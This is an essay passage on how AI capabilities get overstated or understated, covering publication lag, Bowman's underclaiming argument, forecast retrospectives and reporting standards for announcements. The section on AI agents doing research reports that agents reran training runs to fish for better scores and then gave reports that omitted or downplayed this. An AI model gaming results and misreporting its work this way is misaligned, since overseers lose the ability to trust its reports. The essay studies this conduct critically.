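The largest audit suggests the opposite error, understatement. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming. An AI model did most of the reading, and 18,574 papers qualified. For 12,668 of them, the audit could use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

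The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, or roughly nine months of progress at the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year. The gap also grew by about four points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers whose full text was available gave the date of their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the rest ran their tests 180 days before publication. The median gap would fall to 3.83 points if the delay were a full year and rise to 14.84 if there were none. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52 points, or about three months. Many papers also named only "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treated as the old GPT-3.5 model. A more generous reading lowers the overall median to 9.01. The evidence for a lag is strong, but the estimate of nine months could easily be wrong by half a year.

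Publishing delays are probably one cause. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 records, found that papers posted online before journal review appeared much closer to the release of the models they tested.

A paper about an old model can mislead readers who don't know which model it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a whole, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. In their invented example, a paper tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without extended reasoning or tools, and its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads this in late 2026 may apply it to much stronger systems.

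The lag makes AI look worse than it is because failures go out of date faster than successes. Newer models can usually do the tasks that older ones could, and may easily do some that the older ones failed. Crediting a result to "AI" rather than to the system tested can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating what other systems can do. A hospital that reads about the success of "AI" may buy a cheaper system than the one in the study.

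Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they do not know how many conclusions would change. They note that a conclusion drawn from an older model is not necessarily wrong. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to test weaker models, but found no such link (estimated difference −0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20). This counts against the suspicion that sceptical academics choose weak models to get the result they want.

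*Frontier Lag* is not evidence about company announcements. It concerns journals describing models that most people have stopped using, which rarely happens in announcements because a company normally tests its newest model and names it. Companies could still be exaggerating what their latest models can do.

### The argument against underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) described the problem five years before Gringras and Salahshoor measured it. Bowman uses *underclaiming* to mean making statements that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are.

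One of Bowman's examples starts with a sound 2017 experiment in which two researchers added misleading sentences to the passages in a reading test. The score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

To see how common such delays were, Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while a newer model called DeBERTa scored 96%.

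Bowman also objects to how people read *adversarial* tests, which consist of questions that a chosen model has already got wrong. That model scores zero by design. If the answers partly reflect opinion, someone could build a test on which a careful person would score zero. Adversarial tests can help engineers find weaknesses, but the scores do not show how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

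Another example is the philosophical argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, defined as a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition. But other researchers wrongly cited it as predicting that models would do badly at language tasks.

Bowman thinks underclaiming makes AI harder to control. A company that sees its system working every day has little reason to trust researchers who insist that the system understands nothing, and may ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. Governments may also prepare for weaker systems than the ones they will face. The argument is plausible, but Bowman gives no evidence that any company has reacted this way.

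Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Bowman proposes no matching rule for successes, arguing that developers repeat successful tests on each new generation of models, while old failures tend to go unchecked. Companies now recheck old failures more often, as they compete to report high scores on benchmarks where earlier models did poorly, such as ARC-AGI-3.

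Apart from the ten papers, Bowman mostly chose examples that fit his argument, as Marcus did. He accepts that hype is real and probably worst in company publicity and the media, and cites Microsoft's 2018 translation claim as an especially clear case. Both kinds of error occur, but their examples can't show which is more common.

### Marcus's examples seven years later

The examples in Marcus's essay can still be useful because enough time has passed to compare what the evidence supported at the time of each claim with what happened later.

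| Claim | When made | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's interview answers were "unedited" (The Economist, 2019) | False | Still false, though newer chatbots need no such selection |
| OpenAI's robot hand taught itself to solve the cube (press, 2019) | False | Still false of that hand |
| A neural network "solves" the three-body problem 100 million times faster (press, 2019) | Overstated | Unchanged, since it only approximated a simplified case |
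| Google is on the brink of software that can converse naturally (The Guardian, paraphrasing Geoffrey Hinton, 2015) | Unsupported | True of chatbots since about 2022 |
| AI will outperform radiologists within five years (Hinton, 2016) | Unsupported | No general win by 2021; AI now helps radiologists find more cancers |
| AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, now or soon (Andrew Ng, 2016) | Unsupported as a general rule | Much closer to the truth, especially for text and pictures |
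| Driverless cars by 2020 (Elon Musk) | Unsupported | Late, but now a commercial service in some cities |
| AI will come to the rescue against fake news in five to ten years (Mark Zuckerberg, 2018) | Unsupported | Not settled, as the ten years end in 2028 |

The claims about existing systems have held up worst, because later progress cannot make them true. The claim that The Economist's interview was unedited, for example, will always be false. The forecasts did better, and several came true in substance, though later than predicted. Marcus chose all of these examples to illustrate hype, so the table does not show how often AI forecasts fail.

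A forecast that comes true may still have been unsupported when people had to act on it. IBM promoted its Watson system for medical diagnosis, and medical partners such as the MD Anderson cancer centre pulled out after disappointing results. Newer models from other companies are much better at diagnosis, but this does not help a hospital that paid for Watson. Hinton also advised people to stop training radiologists, and a medical student who took that advice in 2016 would have given up a career that still exists.

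Without a deadline, almost any forecast can eventually look right. Someone who predicts driverless cars "next year" for ten years and is right only the last time has still made nine wrong forecasts. A failed forecast may also have been reasonable. If a careful forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about one in five should not happen.

Marcus said that natural conversation was still a long way off, but ChatGPT was conversing fluently three years later. He was right, though, that success at Go was weak evidence about language. ChatGPT's fluency came mainly from learning to predict huge amounts of text, an approach he had underestimated, rather than from the self-play used to master Go.

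He was more accurate about self-driving cars. In 2019, he described the general view that full autonomy was many years away "except in limited conditions", which fits Waymo's service in selected cities fairly well. His warning of a collapse in AI funding has not come true.

Marcus's most sweeping forecast was that an AI able to replace many jobs "does not and will not exist in the foreseeable future". "Does not" was right in 2019, but "will not" now looks doubtful. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. In an earlier trial by a colleague, AI had failed every task. A worker would need to do better than 65% to keep the job, so the result does not show that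 AI can replace Epoch's staff. But by the standard Marcus applied to Hinton, his own forecast was also unsupported.

### Overstatement and intent

Saying that companies *exploit* the way people infer ability implies that they do it knowingly. An overstatement can also result from carelessness, a sincere mistake, or a process whose effect nobody intended.

Prosecutors accuse Nate's founder of deliberate deception, while the faulty charts at the GPT-5 launch look like carelessness. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes an apparently sincere mistake. Researchers reported differences between two ways of running an AI model on radiology images, then discovered that both had used the same prompt and withdrew the claim.

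A company can also inflate a score without lying or meaning to mislead, for example by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates whether luck in such a selection could explain a model's published lead. It makes no claim about whether any company tested versions in secret, because that cannot be determined from the scores.

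Omissions are just as hard to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500. The tests may have become too easy, but developers could also have left them out because of cost or for strategic reasons. Gringras and Salahshoor are equally cautious about why academics write "AI" when they mean one model. Those academics may believe the model is representative, be following a common style, or want attention.

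### Research write-ups by AI agents

Overstatement can occur even without a publicity department. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. One agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Claude Fable 5, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Adjusted for training speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

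The agents' reports were more flattering than these results. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. During the work, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better saved versions of the model. Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the agents' methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work.

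The transcripts show that both agents had noted that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Even with the transcripts, Owen and Bye could not tell whether the agents were cheating intentionally, genuinely confused or behaving incoherently. A human researcher who left such a record would have much more trouble claiming confusion, but it is less clear that the text a language model writes while working explains what it does next.

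Other studies suggest that the problem is common but not universal. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a sample of 135 papers written by AI agents. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a project with a better record. In its first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The project kept a ledger that linked reported numbers to the files behind them, which may have made errors easier to find, though comparing these studies cannot prove it.

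Claims are easiest to check when someone already knows the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, whose human authors then judged the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts. The test is well designed, but two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

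### Telling the explanations apart

Published evidence can usually show that a claim was overstated, but it rarely shows why. A mix of overstatements and understatements is evidence against a deliberate plan. Errors that consistently favor the company could come from deception, but they could also arise if the company rechecks only disappointing scores, which would inflate its published results even if every employee was honest.

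Internal records can separate these explanations. Sworn testimony about Tesla's 2016 video, for example, established that the company had the facts its caption left out. Outsiders can also look at how an announcer responds when told that an announcement gives a misleading impression. OpenAI changed its wording in August 2026 after mathematicians objected that their field had not been stuck for a decade. Marcus complained in 2019 that researchers often met exaggerated reports of their work with silence or "quiet approval". Silence is weak evidence of intent, because people miss messages and avoid arguments. But a company that repeats a claim after learning that it misleads can no longer call it an innocent mistake.

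## What a rigorous announcement would contain

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote six questions for readers to ask about any AI result. In *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, Marcus introduced them with a Microsoft program that the company said could answer questions about a document as well as a person could. He objected that the text spelled out every answer. In a story he made up, Alexander points out a cat and Chloe goes to pet it. Microsoft built the program to answer questions such as who went for a walk, but not to infer whether Chloe saw the cat. Current chatbots can easily make that inference, but Microsoft's test did not measure it.

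| Question | Example of a fault it can expose | What a reader could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system actually do? | OpenAI's robot hand "solved" a cube by carrying out another program's moves | How often it failed |
| How general is the result? | Microsoft's reading test required no inference | Whether the model had seen the questions before |
| Can I try my own examples? | A journalist chose GPT-2's interview answers | Whether the public gets the version the company tested |
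| Which humans did it beat, and by how much? | GPT-4's "top 10%" came from a weak group of candidates | Whether the gap is more than luck |
| How far does this take us towards genuine AI? | Success at Go says little about conversation | Often nobody knows yet |
| Would it work with other data, without much retraining? | A car trained by day may fail at night | Whether it works reliably by day |

The list has no question about the number of attempts, earlier work or outside checks. A reader who asked all six questions about Anthropic's ART enzymes would not have learned that a team in Copenhagen already knew about the repeats. The questions are also mainly useful for catching overstatement. Someone who reads that AI failed at a task should ask which model failed and whether a better one was available.

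Marcus wanted researchers to answer the questions themselves, in a section on limits in every paper. His essay in The Gradient opens with AI researcher Sebastian Risi's suggestion that the abstract, the part most people read first, should have a compulsory field for limitations.

### Eight things to disclose

An announcement should begin with the exact claim and its limits. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks testers to define an ability before they measure it, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. For example, "understands science" is too vague to test, but testers could use "answers graduate-level science questions" instead.

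Readers also need to know the system's version, settings and tools. According to the network, testers should always score different models' answers the same way, but may run each model differently to find out the best it can do. By this rule, OpenAI could fairly report GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with its own settings, but should not have set it beside an older model's score from the standard harness.

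The choice of test can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

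The announcer should count every attempt, since even a poor system will eventually produce a good clip. Engineers can leave out the practice runs they make while developing the system if they fix the number of test runs in advance, but they should still describe the practice. The network asks testers to record each change to the system, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

Human help includes choosing the problem, arranging the objects, taking over the controls and picking the best answer. Anthropic's protein announcement handled this well by separating what its staff did from what Claude did.

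If the announcement compares the system with people, it should describe who the people were, how many took part and what resources they could use. Omitting a human comparison can also mislead. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests of chemistry and biology. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the rest. For one of the six tests, however, the experts had taken a harder version.

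An announcement should give a measure of uncertainty for every score. If it claims a result is a first, it should also describe the search for earlier work. OpenAI's posts about ten Erdős problems included no such description.

An announcement should say who checked the result and what they had access to. Someone who ran the system on their own examples can vouch for much more than someone who read a draft. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also asks testers to disclose their relationship with the developer. Outside testers can make the check stronger by keeping the questions secret until the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that does this.

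### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system can do this | One real success, with all human help disclosed |
| It does this reliably | Repeated trials under the same conditions, with every failure counted |
| It works in general | Trials with different objects, places or wording, preferably chosen by outsiders |
| It does this better than people | A comparison with the relevant people in their normal working conditions |
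| Nobody has done this before | A literature search, and questions to specialists |

Repeated trials show less than most people expect. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a failure rate of about 14%, because a robot that fails that often has a 5% chance of a perfect record (0.86^20). After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 perfect trials.

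When some trials fail, a *confidence interval* gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One common method is the Wilson interval. If a share *p* of *n* trials succeed, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
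| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The Canadian guidance compares two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their intervals, 74% to 89% and 79% to 92%, overlap. Overlap alone does not prove that two models are equally good, especially if they answered the same questions. But even if the second model got everything the first got right plus four more, which is its best case, the evidence that it is better would be weak. If the two were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model one time in eight.

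An average can also hide how a system fails. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks might solve the same seven out of ten every time, so users can learn which ones to avoid. Or it might have a 70% chance on every task, and so only a 17% chance of solving a given task five times in a row. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on tests that ran 14 leading models five times on each task and also varied the wording of the instructions. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

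More trials of the same kind do not establish that a system works in general. Repeated trials with T-shirts can give a precise estimate of how well it handles T-shirts, but they don't show how well it handles bed sheets. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that people who report benchmark results may confuse different notions of performance. A score is exact for the questions on the test but only an estimate for other questions, and a poor one if they are of a different kind.

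### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI followed most of these rules when it built a benchmark from unsolved mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) begins with four of Terence Tao's complaints about the evidence that AI can solve such problems: people announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, do not make clear how much mathematicians helped, and may be announcing solutions that partly exist in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

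Bloom chose the problems in advance, picking the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open on his website. A human solution to any of them would have to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no human guidance or internet access, only mathematical software and an offline library of papers. It must write a proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checks that it proves or disproves the exact statement Bloom approved.

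GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and two Anthropic models solved none. Two successes against zero would be weak evidence that Astra was better, but Astra also solved the same two problems again in all eight of Epoch AI's extra attempts, whereas the other four models had failed all eight of their attempts at them.

With larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems in at least one attempt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports these successes separately and states that the score is still 3%. It also reports that all 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems failed, and that reaching the five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. A company could have truthfully announced that its model had solved five important open problems and omitted the score, the failed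 attempts and the cost.

Adamczewski and Bloom also disclosed their own mistake. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software used Sol's lower rates, which gave every attempt nearly twice the intended budget. They recalculated the costs and removed a solution that had cost $405. It was the run's most newsworthy result, a disproof of a conjecture Erdős first posed in 1931. They acknowledged that the correction was imperfect, because the software had shown Astra the wrong remaining budget, which might have affected its pacing.

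The benchmark can understate a model's mathematical ability, since a model may find a proof but run out of money before writing it in Lean. OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The score also does not measure originality, since a model might solve an open problem with a small change to a known method.

A rigorous announcement would also date the score. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Astra's 3% was accurate for one $300 attempt per problem, but it was a poor guide to what AI could do two months later with more money.

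### Reporting standards in medicine and AI

Medicine has had a checklist for reporting trials, CONSORT, since 1996, and many medical journals require authors to submit a completed copy. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension for trials of AI systems, adds 14 items, including the version of the system, the skills its users need, how people and the system work together, and an analysis of its errors. Another framework, GRADE, rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Oh argues that CONSORT and GRADE improved medical practice by making researchers report existing experiments honestly, without requiring new ones.

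The nearest equivalent for AI companies is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to disclose, among other things, how many questions a test had, how they prompted the model, how they recruited the human experts, and what result would have changed their conclusion. Like CONSORT-AI, it covers the quality of the report, not of the test, so a company could follow it perfectly and still describe a bad test.

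Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist published after all three reports. Of its 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would have proved the conclusion wrong. All three researchers were grading the companies against a standard they had helped write, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

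*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The 96.5% figure may make reporting look worse than it is, because it counts results that omit "temperature", a setting for randomness that some models do not let users change.

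None of the AI standards covers a whole announcement. The international network's guidance covers automated tests but not how to interpret the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers reporting, including how to qualify a claim. Princeton researchers want the draft to warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliability. NIST is also seeking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI improves people's performance. The NIST guidelines are voluntary, and when a company publishes on its own website, no journal editor will ask for a missing checklist.

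### A robot that folds shirts

Suppose a company releases a one-minute video of a robot folding a shirt, with this text:

> Meet Pleat, the first robot that does your laundry. It taught itself to fold clothes as well as you do, and it never gets tired.

The company, the robot and the results below are invented.

| Wording | What the company tested |
|---|---|
| "does your laundry" | Folding only, after an employee had laid each item flat on a table |
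| "clothes" | It folded 18 of 20 T-shirts and 3 of 10 long-sleeved shirts |
| "taught itself" | It learned from 400 hours of people folding by remote control |
| "as well as you do" | It took 90 seconds per T-shirt, while three employees averaged 10 seconds |
| "first" | Nobody had searched for earlier folding robots, and several exist |
| "never gets tired" | The longest session lasted half an hour |

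A corrected version could read:

> Our robot folded 18 of 20 T-shirts it had never handled. It dropped one and rolled another into a ball. It did worse with long-sleeved shirts, folding only three of ten. Someone has to lay the shirt flat first, and the robot then takes a minute and a half, compared with ten seconds for a person. It learned from 400 hours of people folding by remote control. Nobody outside the company has tested it yet, so we are lending it to two universities, which will choose their own shirts. You can watch all 30 attempts.

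This version is longer than the original, but it includes a success, a failure and an unsolved problem. Customers can learn from it that the robot will not empty a laundry basket, and engineers can see what to work on next.

The company could put the extra detail specialists would need in a linked technical note. The note should define a successful fold, list the software version and describe the practice runs. It should also give the 95% intervals: 70% to 97% for T-shirts and 11% to 60% for long sleeves. These do not overlap, so long sleeves are probably harder to fold.

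### Cost, secrecy and speed

Careful testing can be expensive. Running every task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, costs about five times as much as running it once, and the international network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice. But a company that can't afford more trials can make a smaller claim, since more exact wording costs nothing. Oh makes the same argument about benchmark rankings. The invented robot company had already run every test it needed for the corrected version.

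Secrecy is a better reason to leave something out, because publishing some details would help attackers or expose future models to test questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body and printing its statement in the report. The Canadian guidance distinguishes between what a tester can tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer. Reed and colleagues add that one example question, with any dangerous parts removed, can show readers what kind of knowledge a test requires. Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for hiding the number of failures, since knowing a robot's success rate doesn't enable a competitor to copy it.

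Companies also work under time pressure, and a long checklist could delay a launch, so McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. A company in a hurry can publish a narrow claim immediately and add dated results later.

Competition is harder to deal with. Oh accepts that researchers who word their claims cautiously may lose out to bolder rivals, and therefore wants conferences to set the same rules for everyone. Those rules would not apply to companies that announce results on their own websites. The studies of health news are somewhat reassuring, since cautious press releases did not seem to get less coverage, but those releases came from research institutions, not technology companies.

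### Readers who see only the headline

Many people will never reach the caveats, however clear they are. Reuel and colleagues designed a summary page for non-specialists with three fixed fields for what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The policy specialists they interviewed had little time and wanted clear conclusions. The researchers have not yet tested whether the page helps people understand scores better. A simpler precaution is to put the limit in the same sentence as the result, so that anyone quoting it has to cut the limit deliberately. This will not always work, since correcting health press releases in the trial improved news headlines only slightly.

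No headline can fit eight disclosures, and a full account in the paper lets specialists and journalists check the claim. Some researchers may feel that they have done their duty if the paper states a limit that the headline omits, but the paper can't correct the impression of someone who never opens it. Similarly, under US advertising law, a footnote that few customers notice doesn't correct a misleading impression.

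An announcement can reasonably leave a limitation to the paper if a typical reader would draw the same practical conclusion without it. For a robot that folds T-shirts, the announcement can omit the shirt sizes but should say that the robot only folds. Honest headlines don't have to be long. "Robot folds 18 of 20 T-shirts" is no longer than "Meet the robot that does laundry". OpenAI could have called its 2019 post "Robot hand completes a Rubik's Cube in two of ten tries" and mentioned the sensors in the first sentence.
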